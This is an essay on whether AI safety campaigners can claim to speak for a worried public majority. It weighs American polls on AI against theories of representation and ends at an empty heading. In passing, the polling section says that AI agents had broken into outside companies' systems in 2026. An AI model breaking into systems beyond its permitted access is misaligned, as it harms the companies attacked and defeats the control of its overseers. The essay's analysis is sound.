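# Can AI safety activists claim to speak for a worried majority?

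## The claim to speak for a worried majority, and who makes it

AI safety activists are campaigners whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe or escape human control. They are not elected, but they can point to opinion polls, most of them American. Pollsters keep finding that most people worry about AI and want governments to control it, but that few rank it among the country's most important issues. Campaigners cite the worry to legislators and journalists, and some say or imply that they speak for an unorganised majority. Whether they are entitled to do so depends partly on evidence of what respondents think. It also depends on what counts as representation, since a person can agree with a campaigner without having chosen him as a spokesman.

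Rob Wiblin (2026) of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, makes the claim unusually plainly. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, he wrote on 25 November that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already believe AI is moving "dangerously fast" and would like developers to take more care. But few of these people, he added, yet find the issue "extremely important". It lacks what pollsters call salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others. If AI risk ranked among the country's top two or three priorities, he argues, the US government could stop the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

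Both times Wiblin invokes these majorities, he links to the same Associated Press story, which Fortune also ran as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The story covers a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the news agency runs with NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed only American adults, so the poll doesn't show what Europeans or Australians think. The 64% chose "too fast", which is milder than "dangerously fast" and doesn't specify a danger. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the reporters, put job losses first, including his own, but also mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*.

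Wiblin adds that these majorities want more care "even if that means reducing the US's lead over China". AP-NORC asked how important it was for the government to compete with China, not whether it should give up a lead. Tom Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* provides better evidence. It describes an April 2026 survey in which the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about the trade-off directly, and most preferred stricter regulation. Judging by this poll, which Wiblin does not cite, the claim is roughly right for Americans.

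He does not claim to speak for anyone. He asks readers to post, write and call, because "what matters is showing what ordinary people think" and AI professionals are too few to do it for them. Yet he also wants readers to help the public "wake up to the problem", and he calls public opinion on AI "very flexible". Both statements are a little awkward for an appeal to what ordinary people think. People who already think AI is moving dangerously fast presumably don't need to be woken up, and if their opinion could easily change, what they think now supports the activists' case less than it seems to.

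### The organisations and their demands

Wiblin is a commentator, but organisations do much of the campaigning. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The AI Policy Institute regularly polls American voters and holds that AI policy "must reflect the will of the people". Its founder, Daniel Colson, separately runs a lobbying group, the AI Policy Network. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the public wants mandatory safety standards for the most advanced systems, rather than banning them or letting companies do as they choose.

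PauseAI, a volunteer movement with groups in more than 15 countries, wants a pause on developing advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding international treaty. It is separate from PauseAI US. ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligent AI and works mainly by briefing lawmakers. More than 100 lawmakers support its campaign in the United Kingdom, and it has briefed over 100 members and staff of the US Congress since mid-2025.

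The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which favours keeping humans in charge of AI. But a prohibition, a pause and safety standards are different policies, and supporters of each cite majority support. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between standards and a ban, most chose standards.

### The argument in premises

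Written out in full, the reasoning behind the claim goes like this:

1. Most people are worried about AI.
2. Their worry supports certain policies.
3. They are too unorganised to press for those policies.
4. Campaigners press for them on the public's behalf.
5. So campaigners speak for the majority.

Premise 1 is the safest. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Justin Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. In three of the four polls with published party figures, most Republicans agreed. How deep the worry goes remains uncertain, because some respondents may have had no view until a pollster asked for one. The response to the 2023 statement on extinction risk raises this possibility sharply. The polls of autumn 2026, taken after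 AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, are evidence on whether the worry is growing.

Premise 2 matters far more. The evidence on it includes the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll on superintelligence, two 2026 polls on legislation, and the fights over state AI laws and data centres. Support for one policy is easily mistaken for support for another. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says its proposal has public support because a large majority of people already want AI slowed down. But the proposal is a global halt to frontier AI development (work on the most advanced systems). In a Quinnipiac University poll from Hendrix's collection that offered both options, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping. PauseAI could fairly reply that both options applied only "until their safety can be evaluated", so the two groups agreed on when the restriction should end,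 though not on what it should be.

The public may worry about AI for different reasons than the activists do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its future, came last among the public's concerns about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First sees lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of one problem, which is that a small set of executives and investors is gathering power that nobody can check. He thinks existential-risk campaigners are fighting the same problem from another side. If he is right, a campaigner against superintelligence may voice the worries of people who never think about extinction. But nearly anyone with a grievance against an AI company could use this reasoning to claim to speak for the same people. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy,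 fears that a popular movement that takes up everybody's concerns will end up dropping existential risk.

The public may be silent because people care but lack the means to act together, or because they do not care very much. Premise 3 needs the first explanation. If the second is right, the public's silence represents it accurately, and a campaigner who breaks that silence adds an urgency that people do not feel. PauseAI's own strategists do not assume that an organised public already exists. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that policymakers "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk", and they propose to build one. The best available tests of the two explanations are how far PauseAI has got and how voters behaved in the November 2026 elections. Opponents of local data centres also complicate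 the premise, since they have organised without much help from AI safety groups.

Testing premise 4 requires comparing each campaign's demand with the exact option that respondents chose. Studies of what people conclude after hearing the arguments also matter, because a campaigner may claim to be asking for what the public would want if it knew more.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because someone can push for exactly what a person wants without speaking for that person.

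### Agreement, interest and standing

A man who tells his town council that his street wants speed bumps could be speaking for his neighbours in one of three ways. He may be reporting that he knocked on every door and most neighbours said yes, which a recount could disprove. He may be speaking as a trustee, someone who looks after other people's interests by his own judgement, and mean that the bumps will save children's lives whatever the neighbours think. Accident figures would help test that claim, but knocking on doors would not. Or he may have a mandate, because the residents held a meeting and sent him.

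The difference shows when the council offers a pedestrian crossing instead. If the residents sent him, he can accept within the limits they set, or go back and ask them. If he only counted how many residents support speed bumps, he doesn't know what they think of a crossing. As a trustee, he would ask which saves more lives.

AI campaigners talk in all of these ways. Some report that most people agree with them, and the Future of Life Institute has made bold reports of this kind. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release on superintelligence, quotes its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that no AI developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK". "We did," he added, "and they think it's unacceptable." According to the institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman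 AI*, the survey covered 2,000 adults in the United States. That is a respectable sample of Americans, but it doesn't show what people in other countries think.

ControlAI's position is closer to "we act in their interest." In its 2025 impact report, ControlAI (2026) described its mission as averting the extinction risks of superintelligence and said that most of the public was "still in the dark" about them. People who have never heard of a risk cannot have agreed with a campaign against it, so ControlAI's claim to act for them has to rest on the risk being real, and it leads with warnings from experts.

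The strongest claim activists could make is that the worried majority has given them standing to speak for it, but this claim has the least support. People who answer a poll don't appoint anyone to represent them, and they can't dismiss a campaigner who later quotes the results. Da Rui and Fournes treat a "public mandate" as something that a pause requires and that PauseAI is still working to create. Some of their fellow endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* have a stronger claim to a mandate. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, is a union and can claim one because delegates from its locals elect its officers, though that mandate comes only from its members. Theorists of representation disagree about whether anyone can acquire standing without an election.

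One of these claims can be true while another is false. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a campaign to stop it serves even people who have never thought about it, so the trustee's claim is true even where the report of agreement is false. If the danger is imaginary, campaigners may correctly report that a majority agrees with them and still be acting against its interests. An elected union leader can have a valid mandate and still misjudge what the members think about AI.

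### Reading the polls

People can rate an AI policy goal as important even if AI is not a salient issue for them. About 8 in 10 of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. This is consistent with Wiblin's remark that the issue is not yet extremely important to people, because AP-NORC asked respondents to rate goals within AI policy, and they could rate every goal highly. To measure salience, a pollster has to compare AI with issues such as prices and health care, for instance by asking respondents to name the most important problem facing the country.

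Intensity is how strongly a person holds a view and how much they would give up for it. Someone may be furious about the data centre planned next door and still vote based on grocery prices. Change Research's question about China partly measures intensity because it attaches a downside to regulation, although respondents don't have to give anything up when they answer.

Pollsters also differ in how they find their respondents. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels of people who had signed up to take surveys online. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Caroline Labow, 2026) outlines AP-NORC's method, which used a probability-based panel whose organisers invite people at random from nearly the whole population. People who volunteer for online surveys may differ from everyone else, perhaps in how they feel about technology, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

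Weighting can partly correct an unrepresentative sample. If young men make up 10% of voters but 5% of a sample, the pollster counts each young man's answers twice. The AI Policy Institute weighted its June 2026 sample by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. This corrects the sample's mix on those traits, but it cannot correct for a trait that the pollster did not measure.

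The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in who gets sampled. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin for a simple random sample of *n* people with evenly split opinion is about 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*. This means that if a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within that distance of the true figure. For the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 likely voters, the formula gives 3.1 percentage points. The institute reports 4.2, which is the margin for a simple random sample of only about 540 people. The difference is probably due to weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others' and so makes the result less stable. The formula also assumes a random sample, so for an opt-in panel the margin is at best a rough guide.

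Question wording usually matters more to claims about majorities than a few points of polling error. In mid-September 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked what AI companies should do about the speed of research and development, and 55% said slow down or stop. About a week later Quinnipiac got 77%. That 22-point gap is far wider than the polls' margins of error, which were 2.5 and 3.5 points. A week of news may account for some of it, but Quinnipiac's question specified "powerful AI systems" and included a condition about evaluating safety. A respondent can agree to wait for a safety check without having much against AI.

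## What makes an unelected spokesperson legitimate

Sharing a majority's opinion doesn't make a campaigner its spokesperson. Political theorists have argued for decades about what does, usually with aid charities and protest movements in mind, and most of their arguments apply to AI campaigners with little adjustment.

### The standard account

The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. *The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) quotes her definition of representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Pitkin also examined two formal conditions, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is an act or process by which the represented give someone standing to speak for them. Accountability is their power to question, correct or dismiss that person. Elections supply both, since voters choose a representative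 at one election and can remove them at the next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* points out that neither condition guarantees good work. A member of parliament who won fairly and can be voted out meets both, even if he is idle.

Campaigners do badly on this account. The public didn't choose the Future of Life Institute or ControlAI and can't dismiss them. These groups also have little reason to respond to public opinion. If next year's polls turned against prohibiting superintelligence, a member of parliament might change position to keep her seat. ControlAI presumably wouldn't, because a shift in the polls wouldn't reduce the danger it campaigns against. If it is right about that danger, it acts in the public's interest and so meets the first half of Pitkin's definition, but it has no particular incentive to meet the second half, which is responsiveness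 to the public.

The encyclopedia entry also describes two lines of work that make this verdict less harsh. In one, Jane Mansbridge contrasts two ways of getting someone to act for you. You can watch him closely and punish him when he strays, or you can pick someone who already wants what you want, for his own reasons, and mostly leave him to it. In the second arrangement, he is accountable to you mainly by explaining what he does. AI safety activists such as PauseAI volunteers look ideal for this in one respect, since they worry about AI without anyone threatening them, but the worried majority didn't pick them. Campaigners can still explain themselves by publishing the exact poll question and saying why they read the answers as they do.

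Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways to constrain unelected organisations, several of which apply to campaign groups. Funders can withdraw their money, courts can punish lawbreaking, other groups can criticise shoddy work, and bad publicity can ruin a reputation. These constraints probably stop a good deal of exaggeration. But they mostly make a group answerable to its donors and peers, so a poll respondent who dislikes what the group says about her has to rely on one of them to notice.

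### A portrait of the public

Saward thinks Pitkin went wrong earlier, by taking the represented for granted, as if their interests were plain and a representative only had to identify them. He prefers to study representative claims, which are public claims by anyone, elected or not, that some person or group stands for others. In his scheme, a maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which relates to a referent. For example, the director of a campaign group might tell a committee of legislators that "the public wants this stopped".

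| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whoever puts the claim forward | The group's director |
| Subject | The person or body that supposedly stands for others | The campaign group |
| Object | The represented, as the maker portrays them | A public that worries about AI and wants it stopped |
| Referent | The actual people | American adults, with all their other opinions |
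| Audience | Those to whom the maker addresses the claim, who may accept or reject it | The legislators |

The maker of a representative claim can be different from its subject. A journalist who writes that ControlAI speaks for ordinary people makes a representative claim with ControlAI as its subject, whether or not ControlAI would say the same about itself.

Most of the trouble lies in the gap between the object, which is a portrait of the public, and the referent, which is the actual people. Saward remarks that the portrait is no closer to the real people than a Rembrandt self-portrait was to Rembrandt, and "worried" is one of the adjectives he lists for how politicians portray their constituencies. The actual people include Ron Theusch, the truck driver who put job losses first. They presumably also include people who use a chatbot all day and still think AI is moving too fast, and people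 who had never considered the matter until an interviewer asked. Calling them a "worried public" leaves out what they worry about, how much, and what else they want from a government. That isn't dishonest in itself, since any description leaves things out. But a union could use the same polls to portray a public afraid for its jobs, and an AI company could use them to portray one that mostly cares about grocery prices.

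The public may not accept a spokesperson's portrayal of it. In the 2005 British general election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the British as deeply concerned about immigration, and Saward concludes from the result that much of the audience didn't accept this portrayal. That conclusion is slightly hasty, because voters may have been as worried as Howard said but voted on the economy anyway. In that case, he was right about their opinion but wrong about how much it mattered to their vote. Election results are hard to read as verdicts on AI for the same reason.

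People can also object to how a spokesperson describes them, which Saward calls "reading back". A typical objection is "Who are you to tell me what I want?" Saward also warns that a claim may silence the people it describes, because a legislator who has heard from their spokesperson may see no need to hear from them. The group's director probably runs little risk of an objection, since hardly anyone follows committee hearings, but that also makes the risk of silencing people higher.

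In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen argues that Saward conflates two kinds of representation, and he uses a trial to distinguish them. A lawyer represents her client before the court (*x* represents *y*). In her closing statement, she also represents him as an innocent bystander (*x* represents *y* as *z*). The prosecutor, whom Fossen doesn't mention, helps show why the distinction matters. She represents the same man as a murderer, and she doesn't need his permission because she isn't acting for him.

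Likewise, anyone may portray the public as worried about AI, including a pollster or an industry lobbyist, and the portrayal should be judged only on its accuracy. Taken literally, "the public wants this stopped" is only a portrayal. It becomes a claim to act for the public if the director then rejects a compromise in the public's name, or suggests that the committee needn't ask anyone else. Polls can test whether the portrayal is accurate, but they can't show that anyone authorized the director to act for the public.

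Saward thinks that people who hold representative claims to a strong standard of truth misunderstand politics. He has a point when a claim describes the people represented as "hard-working" or "patriotic". His view is much less convincing when a campaigner cites "64% of Americans", because giving a number invites people to check it.

### Whose acceptance counts

In 2006 Saward described how representation works and deliberately set no test of legitimacy. A later chapter, *Liminal representation*, supplies one. A representative claim is democratically legitimate when the appropriate constituency, meaning the people a spokesperson claims to stand for, goes on accepting it intentionally and voluntarily, under conditions that let its members choose openly and without coercion. The constituency, rather than the audience, judges the claim. Saward adds no separate standard for what a good representative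 would be like, so even a foolish spokesperson is legitimate if the constituency freely accepts the claim.

This test rules out some evidence that campaigners cite. The British lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign belong to its audience, so their support, however useful, can't show that the public accepts ControlAI. The MPs among them have a mandate from voters, but only to sit in the House of Commons. Polls about AI don't show public acceptance of ControlAI either, because respondents can't intentionally accept a claim they have never heard of.

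By Saward's test, then, the activists' claim to speak for the majority is unproven, though it may be true. He concedes that evidence of acceptance can be hard to find, but thinks this is a reason to look for it. A pollster could do so fairly easily by telling respondents that a certain organisation says it speaks for people who are worried about AI, describing its demands, and asking whether the organisation speaks for them.

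It is less clear whom the pollster should ask. If the constituency is every adult, it includes the minority who are content with AI and will say no. If it is everyone who worries about AI, it includes both people who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction. A group that claimed to speak only for those who fear losing control of AI would probably win their acceptance easily, but it would need evidence that they are a majority before calling them one.

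Laura Montanaro argues that self-appointed representatives are democratic only if the people affected by the issue can authorise them and hold them to account, which is a stricter test than acceptance. People can do both without voting. They can authorise a group by joining it or marching with it, and Saward says the forms of accountability Montanaro discusses include voice (complaining) and exit (leaving).

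Representation goes wrong when people other than those represented authorise the spokesperson. For example, a charity might claim to speak for warehouse workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, but live on grants from three donors who fear extinction. It would reply politely when the workers complained, but change its strategy when the donors did. Before long it would probably portray the workers as deeply worried about superintelligence. This could happen without anyone lying, because hiring staff who impress the donors would be enough. PauseAI's volunteers are better off than these workers because they can at least leave, whereas poll respondents have no way to leave because they never joined.

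Montanaro's test also makes a danger harder to speak about legitimately the more people it threatens, which seems odd. A group warning about a chemical spill in one valley could pass by holding a few meetings there, but a group warning that superintelligence could kill everyone could hardly ever pass, because no survey or membership list comes close to authorisation by all of humanity. It seems better to treat authorisation as a matter of degree, and to expect a group to claim no more of it than it has.

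### When the audience picks the spokesman

In December 1955, on the fourth day of the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, the mayor met a delegation of Black residents and demanded to know who their spokesman was. Everyone looked at Martin Luther King. In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, Salkin (2021) takes this as a model of how people come to represent others without an election. She argues that someone becomes an informal representative through "audience uptake", which means that an audience sincerely takes that person to speak or act for a group. This can happen even if the person didn't volunteer and the group didn't agree.

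Salkin lists some signs of uptake. The audience may ascribe the speaker's statements to the group, treat him as a credible source about it, rely on him to learn what its members want, or invite him to stand in for them. All of this could easily happen to an AI campaigner. If a committee asks him what people are afraid of and reports his answer as the public's view, it now sees him as the public's representative, even if he came to talk about computer security.

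It makes no difference whether the committee was foolish to rely on him. In one of Salkin's examples, a student called Ambor, who grew up in Jamaica, sits in an American seminar where her white classmates turn to her to hear about growing up Black in the United States. They know where she comes from, so they have no excuse for treating her as a spokesperson for Black American students. But because they do, she has real power over what they think of those students. Salkin answers readers who feel that Ambor isn't a "real" representative by distinguishing whether an audience has given someone the role from whether it should have.

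This also explains how Salkin and Saward can name different judges without contradicting each other. Salkin describes how a person comes to hold the role, while Saward describes when the role is democratically legitimate. Every legislator may treat a campaigner as the voice of the public even though the public has never heard of him.

Salkin argues that informal representatives' power gives them duties to the people they represent, even when they never wanted the role, though their willingness affects what those duties are. A campaigner speaking to a committee could fulfill a modest version of these duties by saying which options the respondents chose between and that they didn't send him.

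Audiences such as legislators also have a duty to notice when they are treating someone as a spokesman, and to ask whether he knows what the group thinks and whether its members accept him in that role. Salkin is wary of audiences relying on each other's choice of spokesman, because this can repeat a mistake and shut out new voices. Reporters and Congress may each listen to a group because the other already has.

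Campaigners might keep in mind a second episode from Montgomery. In January 1956 the mayor met three little-known Black ministers from outside King's organisation and told the press that the dispute was settled. He was trying to get newspaper readers to accept the ministers as spokesmen. On Salkin's account his own announcement wasn't uptake, because he knew who led the boycott. A legislator who wants a weak AI law could do much the same by finding the most accommodating safety group and announcing that the worried public is satisfied.

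### Campaigns that change minds

Testing a spokesperson against public opinion assumes that the opinion existed beforehand. Lisa Disch doubts that it usually does. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she notes that theorists expect representatives to respond to what people want, but researchers such as Philip Converse and John Zaller find that what people say they want depends heavily on context. Disch thinks the fault lies with the theorists' expectation, not with citizens. In her view, representation mobilises people, and in doing so helps them form preferences and become a group in the first place.

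Matching what people already think can't be the only test of a spokesperson's legitimacy. A union organiser arrives at a factory where every worker thinks her sore wrists are her own bad luck. After a month of meetings, the workers see a common injury and demand a slower production line. A survey in the first week would have found almost no support for that demand, but it would be wrong to say that the organiser misrepresented them. As Fossen summarises Disch's argument, if representatives shape preferences, those preferences can't serve as an independent benchmark for judging the representatives. PauseAI would fail a test based only on existing opinion, because it is openly trying to build a constituency.

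*Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), a Democracy Paradox interview with Disch, who also sits on the city council of Ann Arbor, Michigan, describes a tension in what people want from representatives. People want to control their representatives but also want them to be creative and bring out things in people that weren't there before, and they can't fully have both.

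This may permit too much. A campaigner who invents a threat, frightens people with it and then cites their fear to Congress has also mobilised a constituency. Disch's safeguard is "reflexivity", which is roughly how well the political system as a whole lets people notice and challenge how others have framed their interests. The American system may do reasonably well by this measure on AI, because companies, unions and opponents of data centres offer rival accounts of the problem. But people who rarely follow the news may hear only one of them. Reflexivity is also little help in judging whether a particular group deserves a hearing, because it measures the whole system.

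*What kind of power can citizens exercise beyond the state* suggests something closer to a test for a single campaign. It argues that the power informal representatives help to create is democratic when it enables the people affected by a problem to see themselves as a collective that can respond. A group might do this by bringing its respondents together in a room, but not by reporting them as a percentage in a briefing paper.

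Fossen thinks Pitkin's demand for responsiveness still holds, and he seems to be right. The "worried majority" may exist as a group only because someone described it, but its members existed beforehand and can disagree with the description. A campaigner can therefore change people's minds and still answer to them. Until they are persuaded, though, the campaigner can predict that they would agree if they heard the arguments, but can't report that they already do.

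### Power instead of representation

In 2000 *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", and theorists of representation have debated the question since. Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, argues that it is beside the point. Her main example is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, which required companies to show that their minerals either came from outside the Democratic Republic of Congo or hadn't contributed to the conflict there. Two advocacy groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped to write the section. Academics and activists in both countries warned that mining companies would leave rather than comply, and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their jobs while the fighting continued. Rubenstein thinks this largely happened, though ENOUGH disagrees. Congolese civil society organisations estimated that the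 section had significantly harmed between 5 and 12 million miners and dependants.

Rubenstein would mainly demand that ENOUGH and Global Witness not misuse their power, because people who write part of a law hold something like a government's power. That demand applies whether or not the two groups represented anyone. A critic who says they represented the miners badly must first prove that they represented them at all, and groups like these generally deny representing anyone. In one survey that Rubenstein cites, fewer than 10% of the international organisations examined claimed to speak for the global South or its organisations.

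Rubenstein compares the two groups that worked on the minerals law with Oxfam, which joined three Ghanaian organisations in 2011 to publish a report attacking Ghana's health insurance scheme. The report argued that the scheme might cover as few as 18% of Ghanaians, while official figures implied 62%. The insurance authority denounced the report as sloppy, but later changed its method and produced a much lower figure. Nobody elected Oxfam either, but she thinks it behaved more democratically and more justly than the two groups did.

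AI campaigners should take Rubenstein's standard seriously, because a large majority can want AI regulated and still get a bad law. If a safety group helps draft a bill that only the biggest companies can afford to obey, or that moves dangerous work to a country with no rules, a poll showing public support for regulation doesn't excuse it. The group would fail Rubenstein's standard even if it passed every test of representation.

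It doesn't make those tests redundant, though. Rubenstein accepts that a charge of bad representation has force against a group that represents people or has promised to, and some AI campaigners come close to promising that. When Anthony Aguirre says that his institute asked humanity about superintelligence and that humanity thinks it unacceptable, he can't credibly say later that he was only exercising influence. The Congolese case also differs because the miners had no vote in the United States. Americans can vote out a legislator who takes bad advice about AI, a protection the miners lacked, but people in other countries are in much the same position as the miners. And Rubenstein's and Saward's approaches lead to much the same conclusion about a group that misreports what voters want, because it directly misuses its power by misinforming legislators about the people they answer to.

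### People who speak only for themselves

Wiblin avoids claiming to speak for anyone and asks his readers to contact politicians themselves. If everyone speaks only for themselves, there may seem to be no representation to criticise.

The French Yellow Vests took this idea to an extreme. Their movement began in November 2018 as a protest against fuel taxes and turned against representatives of every kind, including its own. *Unrepresentative Claims* (Hayat, 2022) describes how Ingrid Levavasseur, a nursing assistant and early leader, founded a party and planned to run for the European Parliament. Other Yellow Vests attacked her so fiercely that she gave up and left the movement. The leaders who lasted tended to be those who insisted they represented nobody. Benjamin Cauchy said he represented only himself, even while running for the European Parliament.

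Hayat argues that such statements contain a hidden representative claim. By refusing to speak *for* the people, a leader shows that he speaks *as* one of them, an ordinary citizen with no mandate and no career to protect. Audiences may then see him as embodying the whole group. This works better than saying "I represent you" when people distrust anyone with a title.

When a nurse in Ohio phones her senator to say that AI frightens her, she speaks for herself and means it. The senator's office counts calls because it assumes that each caller stands for many people who didn't call. That assumption is reasonable if callers resemble everyone else, but not if most of them read about the campaign on a website for people planning careers with social impact. The nurse has done nothing wrong, but anyone who adds up the calls and presents them as the public's view is making a misleading claim. Wiblin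 wants the calls to show "what ordinary people think", which is a claim that also covers people who didn't call.

### Does a warning need a majority?

Campaigners could reply, more radically, that none of this applies to them because they are giving a warning. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge doesn't survey the residents before telling the town council. Whether the crack exists doesn't depend on what they think, and if they all thought the bridge was fine, she would have more reason to speak up.

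This is correct as far as it goes. We should judge whether superintelligence would be dangerous by the evidence, and a campaigner with good evidence should be heard even if 90% of the public disagrees.

An engineer who knows a town's bridge is cracked can, like anyone else, recommend closing it for two years, but someone who answers to the residents has to decide. Closure may cut part of the town off from the hospital, and her knowledge of the cracks doesn't tell her how much of that the residents should put up with. Similarly, AI safety campaigners can assume agreement about the goal without a poll, because hardly anyone wants to die in a catastrophe, but they can't assume agreement about the means. People who all want to survive may still disagree about whether to ban a technology or regulate it, and about how much risk they would accept for new medicines.

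The reply also doesn't defend anything the campaigner says about a majority. The engineer doesn't need a petition to warn the council about the crack, but if she brings one, the signatures have to be real. She would bring it because the council doubts her or fears the voters, and a petition gives it a reason to act anyway. If the signatures turn out to be doubtful, councillors will start to doubt her warning as well.

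How useful this reply is to a group depends on what the group has asked for. ControlAI leads with warnings from experts, so it loses fairly little by falling back on them. The Future of Life Institute can't do the same, because it wants a prohibition that lasts until there is, among other things, strong public support for lifting it, which makes public opinion part of its demand.

### Four questions for the cases

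A campaign can pass some of these tests and fail others, so it helps to ask four separate questions about each case. The first two are about whether the campaigner describes public opinion accurately, and the last two are about his standing as a spokesperson. If the answer to either of the first two is no, he shouldn't say that most people want what he wants. If he falls short only on the last two, he can still say so, but he shouldn't claim to speak for them.

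1. Do people hold the view? One poll is weak evidence, because some respondents will have made up an answer on the spot. It is more convincing if different pollsters get similar results with different wording, and better still if people keep to their answer after hearing the other side.

2. Do they hold it for this policy? A person who picked "slow down" hasn't endorsed a halt, and a person who would accept a ban may prefer something milder if a pollster offers it.

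3. Could they reject the spokesperson? They would need to find out that he is speaking for them, and have some way to object that costs him something, such as leaving his organisation or backing a rival. A right to complain that nobody notices is worth very little.

4. Would they accept the spokesperson if they knew of the claim? This is the hardest to answer, since it asks about something that mostly hasn't happened. The best evidence would be a survey that put the claim to people directly, or a record of what they do when they meet the group. Agreement on policy isn't enough to go by. Suppose Congress offered strict testing of the most dangerous systems and nothing at all for workers. A campaigner who fears extinction might gladly take the deal, and a truck driver who fears for his job, and who gave the pollster the same answer, might want to know who had agreed to it on his behalf.

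## The 2023 extinction statement: agreement without priority

People are most likely to make up an answer on the spot when a question is new to them, and in the spring of 2023 most Americans had given little thought to whether AI could wipe out humanity. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

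On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group with close ties to the effective altruism movement, showed the statement to American adults and asked what they thought of it. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and kept the 2,407 who passed its attention checks. Because Prolific's members aren't typical Americans, it adjusted the results to match the adult population in age, sex, race, income, education, party and place.

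In a US survey, an estimated 58% of adults supported the statement and 22% opposed it. When the question was about agreement instead of support, the figures were 59% and 26%. Support was lowest among the youngest adults, but most of them still supported it. A campaigner could fairly have said that most Americans agreed with the statement. Yet in the same survey, 68% worried "only a little bit" at most about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, compared with 72% in April, before the statement came out.

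Rethink Priorities also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. The mean is misleading because a minority of very high guesses pulls it up. But someone who believed there was even a 15% chance that everyone would die would presumably worry more than a little. Some respondents may have been fatalistic or felt that 2100 was a long way off. The researchers cautioned that people may not have understood what the percentages implied, which seems the likelier explanation for many respondents.

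In a similar poll in April, Rethink Priorities had asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, rather than to agree or disagree with a single claim. Nuclear war got 42% and AI got 4%, the lowest share of the five specific causes offered. That low share doesn't show that the people who agreed with the statement in June didn't mean it. Only 8% picked a pandemic, and hardly anyone would infer that Americans in 2023 thought pandemics didn't matter. Rethink Priorities also didn't ask how much people worried about nuclear war in their daily lives, and they may have worried about that only a little as well.

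### Why some people disagreed

Later in 2023 the group asked a new sample of 1,101 people whether they agreed with the statement, and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other priorities were more important. Another 23.4% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 21.6% said that it wasn't a threat yet. (A comment could count under more than one heading.) One respondent, who had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, pointed out that 39 years had gone by. Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

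The statement probably provoked many of the comments about other priorities, because it put AI next to pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one respondent wrote. People who thought this could still have wanted strict rules for AI, and several said it needed monitoring. Others brought up climate change, which the statement left out. Respondents younger than the median age mentioned other priorities more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%). The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, however, and would want to see it repeated.

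The 36% is a share of those who disagreed, not of the public. If it also held for the 26% of adults who disagreed in the June poll, about 9% of adults objected that other things mattered more. This estimate is rough because the researchers didn't weight the follow-up sample and half the people whose comments they sorted were 30 or younger. But it suggests that few Americans rejected the statement because they ranked AI below other problems.

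A larger group agreed with the statement but wasn't very worried. In June, 59% of adults agreed with it and 68% worried only a little or not at all, so at least 27% must have done both. The follow-up doesn't explain much about why, because the researchers didn't sort the comments of people who agreed and found that many of them simply repeated that AI was risky.

### Four ways to understand the gap

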